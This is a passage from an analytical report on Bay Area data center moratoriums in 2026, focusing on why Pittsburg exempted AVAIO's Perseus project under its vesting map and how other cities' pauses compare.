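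The second exception would help if the state passed a law requiring cities to restrict data centers, but Section 65858 only permits a moratorium.

Courts have not readily narrowed the protection that vesting maps give. In one case described by the law firm Perkins Coie, opponents of a project argued that these maps had no force in the coastal zone because a state commission reviews local decisions there. The appeals court rejected the argument.

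### What AVAIO's map protects, and for how long

The City of Pittsburg approved a vesting tentative map for the whole plan area, about 76 acres on both sides of the canal. The map probably lets AVAIO rely on the 2024 specific plan, among other rules. The older industrial zoning might otherwise still govern, because AVAIO applied for the map before the council rezoned the land. But the municipal code makes an exception for changes that the applicant requests, and AVAIO's subsidiary had requested the rezoning.

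AVAIO does not appear to have a development agreement, a contract in which a city promises a developer stable rules for a set number of years, usually in exchange for public benefits. The 2024 council documents listed by Contra Costa News do not include one, and the December 2025 settlement with the Center for Biological Diversity mentions one only as an example of an approval the city might give later.

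Without such a contract, AVAIO's protection depends on the deadlines in the municipal code.

| Event | Effect on the right to build under the 2024 rules |
|---|---|
| AVAIO gets no final map approved by 4 November 2027 and no extension | The right ends |
| AVAIO records a final map for a phase | The right continues for one year in that phase |
| AVAIO submits a complete building permit application within that year | The right continues until the building permit expires |
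| The year passes without an application or an extension | AVAIO keeps the lots but loses the right |

A final map is the version that legally divides the land. The planning commission can extend the first deadline by up to five years and the one-year period by another year. If AVAIO has to build enough public works outside the site, each final map it files for a phase also adds three years, up to a total of ten years.

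It is unclear which of these stages Phase 1 had reached. In November 2024 the city listed the whole plan area as three parcels, but by December 2025 it listed the Phase 1 site under a single new parcel number. AVAIO may have recorded a final map in between, although a county can renumber land for other reasons, such as a boundary adjustment. If AVAIO did record one, the one-year period would end by about 11 December 2026 unless it had applied for a building permit or an extension.

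If AVAIO missed that deadline, it would fall back under the *Avco* rule, and a new ordinance could then stop Perseus. AVAIO has spent years on its approvals, so it is unlikely to miss it. But opponents could check how secure the project is by asking the city when it recorded any final map and when it received a building permit application.

A moratorium could lengthen AVAIO's protection. The municipal code excludes up to five years of a development moratorium from the life of a tentative map. State law limits this exclusion to moratoriums that prevent or delay a final map, and a pause on data centers may do neither, because an owner can divide land without deciding what to build. If the exclusion did apply, a full two-year pause would move the first deadline from November 2027 to November 2029.

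### Whether Phases 2 and 3 are protected too

The same map covers the 54 acres south of the canal. If it protects the later phases there as well, the council may not be able to enforce the moratorium against AVAIO on that land, even though the moratorium seemed to give residents the pause they had requested on those phases.

AVAIO could rely on the wording of the law. A vesting map protects a developer's right to proceed under a set of rules, and the 2024 rules allow a data center in any phase and require the zoning administrator to approve a building that meets the plan's standards. The legislature wanted to protect developers from changes like a moratorium adopted two years later.

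The city could answer that nobody has proposed a building there to protect. Its code normally requires an applicant for a vesting map to submit the size, design and intended use of each building, though staff can waive this. The City of Pittsburg's *Final Environmental Impact Report* assumed a data center only for Phase 1 and analyzed the later phases as warehouses or other workplaces. In the settlement, AVAIO agreed that their uses had "yet to be determined". A court might doubt that AVAIO had a vested right to a use it had not yet chosen.

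AVAIO probably has the better argument, because the statute protects the rules and does not require a finished design. The city would have a stronger case if the map application had shown warehouses south of the canal, because it could then argue that a data center there was a new project.

Neither side needs to settle this soon. AVAIO would first have to design a second data center and, if it were of similar size, probably get another exemption from the Energy Commission. If AVAIO had applied on 26 October 2026 and the Commission again took 21 months, the decision would come in late July 2028, about three months before the longest possible moratorium would end. A proposal for a smaller building with less than 50 MW of generators could avoid that step and reach the city much sooner.

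### Other ways to stop or change Perseus

The settlement does not prevent the city from acting against Perseus, because the parties agreed that it would not impair the city's police power, its general authority to regulate for public health, safety and welfare. But each of the city's remaining options has obstacles.

The city had little room to refuse the permits Perseus still needed after its design approval. Davis wrote in the email published by Contra Costa News that the county fire district would review the fire suppression system before the city issued building permits. Officials check such applications against fixed codes, and if the plans comply, staff normally have to issue the permit, whatever they think of data centers. Final maps usually go to the council, but state law requires it to approve one that substantially matches the tentative map.

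If the city refused the permit anyway, AVAIO could ask a court to order the city to issue it. The city would pay its own lawyers and perhaps some of AVAIO's costs. AVAIO would find it harder to win compensation for the delay. In *Landgate v. California Coastal Commission* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that a delay caused by an agency's legal mistake over a permit was not a taking of property. The court made an exception for positions so unreasonable that their only purpose was delay. A council that had publicly promised to hold up the permits until AVAIO gave up would risk falling within that exception.

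Stalling would not achieve much either, because if the city takes more than 30 days to process a complete grading or design application, Pittsburg's code extends AVAIO's one-year period by the extra time.

The city can still require AVAIO to meet every condition of its approval. Staff could require proof that the chillers will meet the noise limits before issuing a permit, and could stop work if AVAIO skipped a wildlife survey. Strict enforcement would not stop the project, but it carries little legal risk and could make the building quieter and cleaner.

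Other agencies also make decisions about the project. In August 2026 the California Department of Fish and Wildlife signed an agreement that lets AVAIO clear and grade the site, fill seasonal wetlands and replace a culvert (*Pittsburg Data Hub Project (Lake or Streambed Alteration Agreement No. EPIMS-CCA-60813-R3)*, 2026). AVAIO will remove about 83 trees. The department posted notice of its decision on 21 August, more than two months after the residents' campaign began. Opponents generally have 30 days from such a notice to sue under CEQA, so they had a new chance to go to court until about 21 September. A lawsuit would have concerned only the department's decision, but it could have delayed work on the site.

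The settlement describes AVAIO's subsidiary as the owner of the property, so the city has apparently transferred the title while still waiting to be paid. If AVAIO missed its deadline to pay, the city might be able to take the site back and, as the owner, let the map expire.

Recovering the land after a missed payment would be the cleanest way for the city to end the project, but AVAIO controls whether that happens. The city cannot refuse a payment that arrives on time, and if it invented a default, AVAIO could sue for breach of contract. Even if AVAIO paid late, a court might give it a chance to pay before it lost the property. The city would also give up the sale price and the expected taxes and power revenue. Once AVAIO has paid in full, the city probably loses this option.

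The city could try to block the data center by having its utility, the Pittsburg Power Company, refuse to supply power. AVAIO says it has a long-term arrangement with the utility and has secured 99 MW, according to Hoodline (2026). If that arrangement is a binding supply contract, canceling it could make the city liable for AVAIO's losses, which might be large because the building cannot operate without power. If it is only a preliminary agreement, the city might have more freedom. But a public utility generally cannot turn away a customer for arbitrary reasons, and AVAIO would argue that the city was using its utility to undo a land-use approval.

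Refusal could also hurt residents. AVAIO might turn to PG&E, whose transmission lines run beside the site. That would probably require new studies and take time, but if it worked, the data center would share a utility with Pittsburg's homes, an arrangement city officials had told residents they were protected from.

The city could **buy AVAIO out**, either by negotiating a price or by using eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use by paying its market value. The land alone cost AVAIO about $10.5 million, nearly eight times the yearly tax revenue that Gale expected from the project. With approvals and access to 99 MW of power, the site is probably worth far more. A buyout would be the most expensive option, but it would carry less legal risk than refusing permits.

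The city could negotiate changes to the project through a development agreement. AVAIO does not have one and may want one, because its current protection depends on short deadlines and it hopes to expand. The council could offer longer protection for Phase 1 in return for quieter equipment, a limit on total power or a promise not to build data centers south of the canal. Both sides would have to consent, so neither would have much to sue over. The agreement would make Perseus more secure, which many opponents would regard as a defeat, but it may be the city's best chance of limiting the later phases if the map already protects them.

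### Whether the pause was useless

Residents who wanted to stop Perseus could fairly call the moratorium useless, because the council's vote did not cancel a permit, delay a deadline or change a condition of the project. The council exempted Perseus for legal reasons, but those reasons don't comfort people who live near the site.

The first 45 days probably had little practical effect on other data centers either. If a developer had proposed another data center as large as Perseus in October, it could not have been ready for approval by 10 December. The pause could have blocked a project in that time only if its application was already well advanced, and there were no public reports of one.

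If Pittsburg had no such application, the pause was unnecessary in the short term and, after the Huntington Park ruling, open to legal challenge. The ordinance's findings should show which threat the council had in mind.

Defenders of the pause can argue that Section 65858 required the council to adopt an initial moratorium before it could extend it to two years. Two years is long enough for a smaller data center to go through the whole approval process. It is also long enough to write permanent rules, which was the purpose of the moratorium that Contra Costa News had suggested in June.

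The city could have started on permanent rules without a moratorium, though. A developer building on an existing lot without a vesting map normally has no vested right until it has a building permit and has done substantial work, so new zoning adopted before then would apply to its project. Under the municipal code, the city can also apply new rules to a subdivision application if it formally began changing them and published a notice describing the change before the application was complete. The council could take both steps within 45 days. They might protect the city as much as the pause itself, since the city has to keep processing applications during a moratorium.

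The law firm Procopio advised data center developers to find out when their rights vest, as well as which approvals they need. If a council announces new restrictions but takes a year to publish a formal notice, developers have time to act on that advice.

The pause may have been most useful as a bargaining tool. AVAIO has talked of expanding to as much as 500 MW, which it could not do with the Phase 1 building alone. Even if the company would probably win a lawsuit over the later phases, a moratorium makes its plans less certain, which tenants and lenders dislike. The council could use that uncertainty to seek limits on noise, power or the number of data centers, but as of 5 December there were no public reports that it had.

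The value of the October vote therefore depends heavily on whether the council extends the moratorium. If it expires, the city cannot adopt another for the same reasons, and a developer could dispute whether any new reasons were really different. If the pause lapsed after 45 days with no new rules under way, Pittsburg would have fewer options against the next data center than it had before the vote.

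## How other Bay Area cities paused data centers

Pittsburg was at least the sixth local government in the San Francisco Bay Area to pause data centers in 2026, and two more followed in November. These governments acted at different stages. Richmond had no proposals when its council voted, while San Francisco's pause applied to developers who had already filed for permits. Gilroy's situation was the most like Pittsburg's, because a data center there had already been approved.

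### Oakley

Oakley, a smaller city east of Pittsburg, adopted the region's first pause on data centers 5–0 on 14 April 2026. The dispute began with the Bridgehead Industrial Project, a plan for ten buildings on 164 acres, the largest covering 936,680 square feet. The developer had included data centers among the proposed uses but withdrew them during the council's March hearing, after public opposition. The council then approved the rest of the project 4–1 and prohibited data centers on the site, Contra Costa News reported.

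Oakley had already dealt with the one site where a developer had suggested a data center. In March, Councilmember Anissa Williams asked for a citywide moratorium. City Attorney Derek Cole told the council that without one, its decision would be harder if a later proposal included a data center. He compared the work ahead to writing the city's cannabis standards.

The members wanted different things from the pause. Cole described it as time to develop regulations, but Councilmember Shannon Shaw told the meeting, "I do not want data centers to come in." Councilmember George Fuller voted for the pause but questioned why the city needed one when it knew data centers were coming. Williams asked whether the council could adopt a two-year ban that night, and Cole told her it could not.

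According to Notice Registry's *Summary of Ordinance 6-26*, the measure prohibited both processing and approving new data center applications. The ban on processing seems to conflict with the 1999 San Juan Capistrano ruling. City staff also meant the moratorium to cover requests to add data centers to the permitted uses of an existing planned development, so they could not be put back into an approved industrial park that way.

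Oakley's pause also had a weakness under the Huntington Park ruling, because the only data center proposal was no longer pending when the council voted. But a developer without an application has little reason to pay for a lawsuit, so the weakness may never matter.

On 12 May, four weeks after the first vote, the council voted 5–0 to extend the moratorium to 14 April 2027. It also told staff to have rules in place by the end of the year, according to Contra Costa News' *Oakley Agrees to Extend Moratorium on Data Centers for 1 Year* (2026). Fuller now supported writing standards. He argued that a quarter of the energy produced in Virginia went to data centers and that electric bills in New Jersey had risen 22% after data centers arrived. Both states have far more data centers than Contra Costa County, and the New Jersey figure does not show how much of the increase data centers caused.

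In November the council approved a permanent ban, which KQED called the region's first. An ordinary zoning ordinance needs a second vote and then a 30-day wait, so the ban may not take effect until early 2027. Developers should not be able to take advantage of the delay, because the moratorium lasts until April.

### Gilroy and Richmond

Gilroy, at the southern end of Santa Clara County, adopted a temporary ban in mid-September. Officials were trying to fix a process that had allowed an Amazon data center to be approved without public input, according to *Gilroy council approves temporary ban on new data centers* (Albanese, 2026). The ban covered new projects, so it seems not to have stopped Amazon's, much as Pittsburg's council later did not stop Perseus.

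Pittsburg and Gilroy had different problems with public participation. Pittsburg held hearings on its technology park in 2024, but few residents knew about them, so better notice might have helped. In Gilroy, the public had no say in the Amazon project, so the city would need to add a step for public input to its approval process. Pittsburg could consider a similar change for Phases 2 and 3, where the zoning administrator can approve buildings without a council vote.

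If Gilroy used the state's 45-day procedure, its first pause ended by 31 October unless the council extended it.

Richmond also adopted a moratorium in September, although KQED reported that the city had no data center proposals. Residents rallied outside City Hall on 15 September to demand a 45-day pause. City staff had already told commissioners in April that the council would discuss whether to order a moratorium, according to Citizen Portal's *Staff* (2026), a machine-written meeting summary.

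Richmond's pause looks the hardest in the region to defend under the Huntington Park ruling, because the city had no data center proposals. But its council was in the best practical position, because no developer held an approval that the city would have to honor, so permanent rules could apply to every future project.

Richmond's first 45 days would have ended by 14 November unless the council extended the pause.

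### San Francisco

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously on 6 October for a 45-day pause on new data centers. *San Francisco passes temporary moratorium on data centers as permanent rules eyed* (Hughes, 2026) described San Francisco, which is both a city and a county, as the first Bay Area county to do so. Oakley had passed such a moratorium almost six months earlier, although *San Francisco and Oakland Pass 45-Day Moratoriums on New Data Centers* (Maxwell, 2026) called San Francisco and Oakland the region's first cities to pass one.

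Supervisor Shamann Walton proposed the measure. He represents District 10, the industrial southeast of the city, where many of its data centers operate and developers have planned more. Walton was concerned about their environmental effects and how little say residents had in some of the projects. His district includes Bayview Hunters Point, where people lived for decades with pollution from industry, trucks and a PG&E power plant that closed in 2006.

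The supervisors paused expansions as well as new data centers, which affected at least one company. NOVVA had planned to expand its data center at 400 Paul Avenue, in Bayview, from 9 to 36 MW by 2028. The finished site would have had a little over a third of the capacity that AVAIO advertises for Perseus. By the November vote, NOVVA's plans were on hold.

The pause also stopped a data center proposed in the Dogpatch neighborhood, according to *San Francisco supervisors pass 45-day data-center moratorium* (Newman, 2026). Maxwell identified a 160,000-square-foot project at 1215 Michigan Street, where a developer had reportedly filed for permits but not started construction. Activists were also fighting two proposals in District 6, one reportedly from Amazon.

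San Francisco could apply its pause to the Dogpatch project because, under the *Avco* rule, filing for a permit does not give a developer a vested right to build. AVAIO's vesting map probably protected Perseus from a similar pause.

About a week before the supervisors voted on an extension, the city's Planning Department reported large gaps in what the city knew about electricity use, water use and pollution at its existing data centers. The department had looked at three standalone buildings but had no complete list of the smaller data centers inside other buildings. A private directory, Data Center Map, lists 15 possible facilities in the city. The city's definition of a data center dated from 2001.

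The planners took no position on adding more data centers. They suggested the city could keep standalone ones out of residential and commercial areas, or require developers to study the effects on nearby communities. They also warned that San Francisco's grid was close to its transmission capacity, and that a 50 MW data center could use as much electricity as 25,000 new homes.

That comparison works out to 2 kilowatts per home, which is plausible at a busy hour. Over a year, 50 MW of constant use would equal the consumption of about 73,000 homes using 6,000 kilowatt-hours each. The planners' figure is more useful for judging whether transmission lines can carry the load, but it understates how much energy the building would consume.

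San Francisco's supervisors voted unanimously on 17 November to extend the city's pause on data centers by 10 months and 15 days, according to *SF Extends Data Center Moratorium, Citing Gaps in Environmental Impact Report* (Maxwell, 2026). The pause should now last until about 5 October 2027. *S.F. supervisors vote to extend pause on data centers for 10 months* (Newman, 2026) reported that the city had said it needed more time to understand the environmental effects.

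By the end of the first 45 days of San Francisco's pause, planners had given the supervisors a report listing missing information and several possible rules to consider before they voted again. Pittsburg's council already had two environmental studies of Perseus, but neither covered a second or third data center.

### Oakland

Oakland's council adopted its own 45-day pause on the evening of 6 October. The vote was 7–0, according to *Oakland becomes latest in Bay Area to enact moratorium* (Russell, 2026). The city attorney had said the measure needed seven votes, so a single defection would have defeated it.

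Opposition in Oakland had grown since August, when the developer Behring announced plans for a former supercomputing site at 415 20th Street, downtown. The company wanted to build an "AI campus" with a 20,000-square-foot data center on the same block as a BART train station, according to *Oakland versus AI Goliath* (Lansing, 2026). On 21 August, hundreds of people attended a meeting in the Fruitvale neighborhood organized by the Party for Socialism and Liberation. Critics were split between a progressive councilwoman and activists who wanted an outright ban, according to GovTech's *Data Center Backlash Grows in Oakland as New Projects Take Shape*.

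Behring had not applied for a permit when a council committee considered the moratorium in September. Yassin found that the company had only sent the city a letter, dated 27 July, asking whether it would need new permits for the building. Behring argued in the letter that the site would operate like a typical office building, with a footprint indistinguishable from that of the previous tenant, Lawrence Livermore Labs. A website associated with the company promised five times the power capacity, but that claim was not in the letter.

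Depending on the answer to Behring's question, the moratorium might not affect the project at all. If Behring could use the building as planned without a new permit, the city would have no approval to withhold. That is less likely with a fivefold increase in power, which would probably require new electrical equipment and permits to install it.

Oakland had one pending application, from Digital Realty. The company runs a four-story data center near Jack London Square that houses more than a dozen internet providers. In late August it applied to increase the site's generator capacity from 0.5 MW to as much as 2 MW. Yassin presumed that the moratorium would stop the application but thought it unclear. Even at 2 MW, the site would have only about 2% of the generator capacity that the Energy Commission counted for Perseus.

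Councilmember Carroll Fife, who sponsored the pause, criticized developers for using non-disclosure agreements that can keep information about a project from officials and residents. She also scheduled a community meeting at a West Oakland church for 24 October, within the first 45 days of the pause. Pittsburg had held its data center workshop with city staff on Zoom almost three months before it adopted a pause.

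The council voted unanimously on 10 November to extend the moratorium to 5 October 2027. The city cannot grant permits to create or expand data centers during the extension, which should cover Digital Realty's application if the added generators count as an expansion. Yassin (2026) reports in *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/15/2026* that planning staff will study options up to an outright ban, and describes the meeting as subdued compared with the earlier fight. By then Fife was presenting the issue more directly as one of race and class, and argued that badly managed industry hurts the poorest residents most.

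### San Jose, San Mateo County and Brentwood

San Jose has tried to attract data centers, and its pause looks like a temporary break from that effort. In mid-October, hundreds of residents, faith leaders and young activists gathered at City Hall, many of them to call for a moratorium. Mayor Matt Mahan defended the expansion (Gaines, 2026, *San Jose Mayor Mahan defends data center expansion as community expresses concerns*).

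Tax revenue is one likely reason for the city's interest. San Jose taxes electricity bills at 5%. A data center that used 625,000 megawatt-hours a year, the estimate for Perseus at full load, and paid $120 per megawatt-hour would spend $75 million a year on power and pay the city about $3.75 million in tax on it. That is well over twice the property tax that Pittsburg's city manager expected from Perseus, and San Jose would receive property tax as well.

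By November, Mahan and several council members wanted to pause data center approvals while the city wrote standards on union labor, clean energy and community benefits (Focal News, *San Jose Moves to Halt New Data Centers*, 2026). The council adopted a temporary ban on 17 November amid growing public pressure (Menconi, *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*, 2026).

San José expected a short pause, which KQED's *San José Could Pause Data Center Approvals Until New Rules Take Effect* put at a few weeks. The council was due to vote on the new standards on 8 December, after months of lobbying that KQED's *San José Council to Vote on Controversial Data Center Rules* described as furious. If the pause followed the 45-day procedure, it would end on about 1 January. An ordinary ordinance introduced on 8 December would probably take effect later, so the council might need a short extension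 or a second urgency ordinance to avoid a gap.

San Mateo County's supervisors adopted a 45-day pause on the same day as San Jose. It covers only the county's unincorporated areas because cities control their own zoning. The county wants to use the time to evaluate regulations and possible environmental effects, according to *San Mateo County supervisors approve temporary data center moratorium* (Maripuu, 2026).

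KQED reported in late November that officials in Brentwood, near Oakley, were interested in regulating data centers, but there were no public reports of a moratorium there by 5 December. Brentwood may not need one if it adopts rules before a developer acquires a vested right.

Elsewhere in California, San Diego's city council unanimously approved a pause on data centers on 27 October, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). Shortly before, Palm Springs had extended its own pause to two years, according to Ramirez's *Palm Springs Extends Data Center Moratorium To 2 Years* (2026).

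### The pauses compared

The table lists the eight local governments in order of their first vote, with the two September votes in alphabetical order. The last column gives each government's status as of 5 December 2026.

| Place | First vote in 2026 | Trigger | Projects caught | Projects exempt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakley | 14 April, 5–0 | Industrial park that might have included data centers | None pending | None | Extended to 14 April 2027; council has approved a permanent ban |
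| Gilroy | September | Amazon data center that got through without public input | Any new proposals | Apparently Amazon's data center | First 45 days over by 31 October |
| Richmond | September | Residents' campaign | None pending | None | First 45 days over by 14 November |
| San Francisco | 6 October, unanimous | Data centers concentrated in the southeast of the city | Expansion at 400 Paul Avenue; new building in Dogpatch | Existing data centers at their current size | Extended to about 5 October 2027 |
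| Oakland | 6 October, 7–0 | Behring's downtown plan | Probably Digital Realty's generators; Behring's plan if it needs a permit | Existing data center at its current size | Extended to 5 October 2027 |
| Pittsburg | 26 October, unanimous | Perseus | Possibly later phases on AVAIO's land | Perseus | Due to expire on about 10 December |
| San Jose | 17 November | Public pressure over the city's growing number of data centers | Projects still awaiting approval | Probably projects with vested rights | Vote on permanent standards due 8 December |
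| San Mateo County | 17 November | Concern about environmental effects | Any in unincorporated areas | Any inside the county's cities | First 45 days end on about 1 January 2027 |

Oakley extended its pause after 28 days, Oakland after 35 and San Francisco after 42, so Pittsburg was not yet unusually slow to extend its own. The 42nd day of Pittsburg's moratorium was 7 December, the date of a regular council meeting. But before San Francisco's supervisors voted, the city's planners had published their findings and a committee had recommended the extension. In Pittsburg, there were no public reports of a scheduled hearing.

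### Whether the approval came before the opposition

Timing explains most of the difference between Oakley and Pittsburg. Oakley residents were already protesting in January 2026, two months before their council voted on the industrial park. The council could still prohibit data centers there, and the developer could give them up and keep its ten buildings. Most of Pittsburg's opponents organized 19 months after the council approved the specific plan and the map. AVAIO had designed Phase 1 as a data center and had no obvious substitute for it.

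Oakley's residents also benefited from a later vote. Data centers were much less controversial in November 2024, when Pittsburg's council approved its project, and most of the local restrictions in the tracker KESQ cited came after that. If Pittsburg had held its hearing in March 2026, many more people would probably have come, even with the same legal notice.

The Oakley and Richmond councils acted early, without a live data center proposal, which made their moratoriums easier to challenge in court. San Francisco's was easier to defend because developers were seeking permits. A city therefore has a fairly narrow period in which it can safely adopt a moratorium, after a developer has applied but before it has a vested right. For Perseus, that period probably ended with the vesting map in 2024. Gilroy seems to have missed its own because its process let Amazon's project through without public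 input.

### City land and city utilities

Pittsburg was the seller of the land and the supplier of the power for its data center, so it had a larger direct stake in the project than the other cities are known to have had in theirs. There were no public reports that Oakley, Oakland or San Francisco was selling land for any of the disputed projects there.

This stake probably made the council more willing to approve Perseus, but it explains the October exemption less well, because even a city with no money at risk would have had to deal with the vesting map. The members' financial interest may matter more in the next decision, because a long extension could keep the Pittsburg Power Company from gaining a second large customer.

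A city that owns a utility may still restrict data centers. San Francisco also has a public power utility, but its supervisors voted unanimously for both the pause and the extension. One difference is that San Francisco's planners worried that the grid might not be able to serve data centers, housing and hospitals at the same time, while Pittsburg's officials expected the grid upgrades for Perseus to benefit other customers.

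San Jose had a financial reason to want data centers even without selling them land, which may be why its leaders paired a short pause with detailed conditions. The city also has more projects to lose. PG&E had received applications for 7.2 gigawatts of new data center demand across its territory, most of it around San Jose, according to GovTech's *Oakley Becomes First Bay Area City to Halt New Data Center Proposals*. That is enough for more than 70 data centers of Perseus's advertised size, although developers often drop projects or apply for power in several places before choosing one.

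### What unions and developers argued

Construction unions supported data centers in both Pittsburg and San Francisco. In Pittsburg, Tim Sbranti defended a project that had already passed its reviews. San Francisco had yet to write its rules when Rudy Gonzalez, who leads the Building and Construction Trades Council there, opposed a permanent ban in a letter the day before the November vote. He thought developers should have a path to approval if they met enforceable environmental and labor standards and paid for the infrastructure they needed.

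Gonzalez also asked the city to treat large commercial data centers differently from smaller research and development sites. The distinction is sensible because a 99 MW building puts more load on the grid than a laboratory's server room. But it would be difficult to apply to a project like Behring's in Oakland, which combines a data center with AI research upstairs. A limit based on megawatts would be easier to enforce than one based on how the owner describes the building.

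Walton promised to involve labor and community groups in writing the permanent rules. Members of the public at a committee hearing on 16 November doubted that data centers would bring many jobs, since few people work in one after it opens. Both sides could be right, because the unions were mainly interested in construction jobs and the speakers in permanent ones. San Jose's proposal for union labor would give the trades a share of the construction jobs but add few permanent ones.

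The developers responded to opposition in different ways. Bridgehead's developer dropped the data centers, giving up relatively little because it could fill the buildings with other industry. Behring presented its plan to Oakland's planners as a continuation of the old use. In San Jose, lobbyists spent months trying to influence the standards before the council voted.

Some in the industry saw power as a bigger obstacle than city councils. California had about 5% of the country's data center capacity, according to the Chronicle story that GovTech reprinted after Oakley's first vote, and that share could fall to 1% if developers completed the projects they had planned elsewhere. Industry experts blamed expensive electricity and long waits for a grid connection. A developer already waiting for a connection would lose less from a ten-month moratorium than one with power available. AVAIO says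 it already has power for Perseus, so a pause that included the project could have hurt the company much more.
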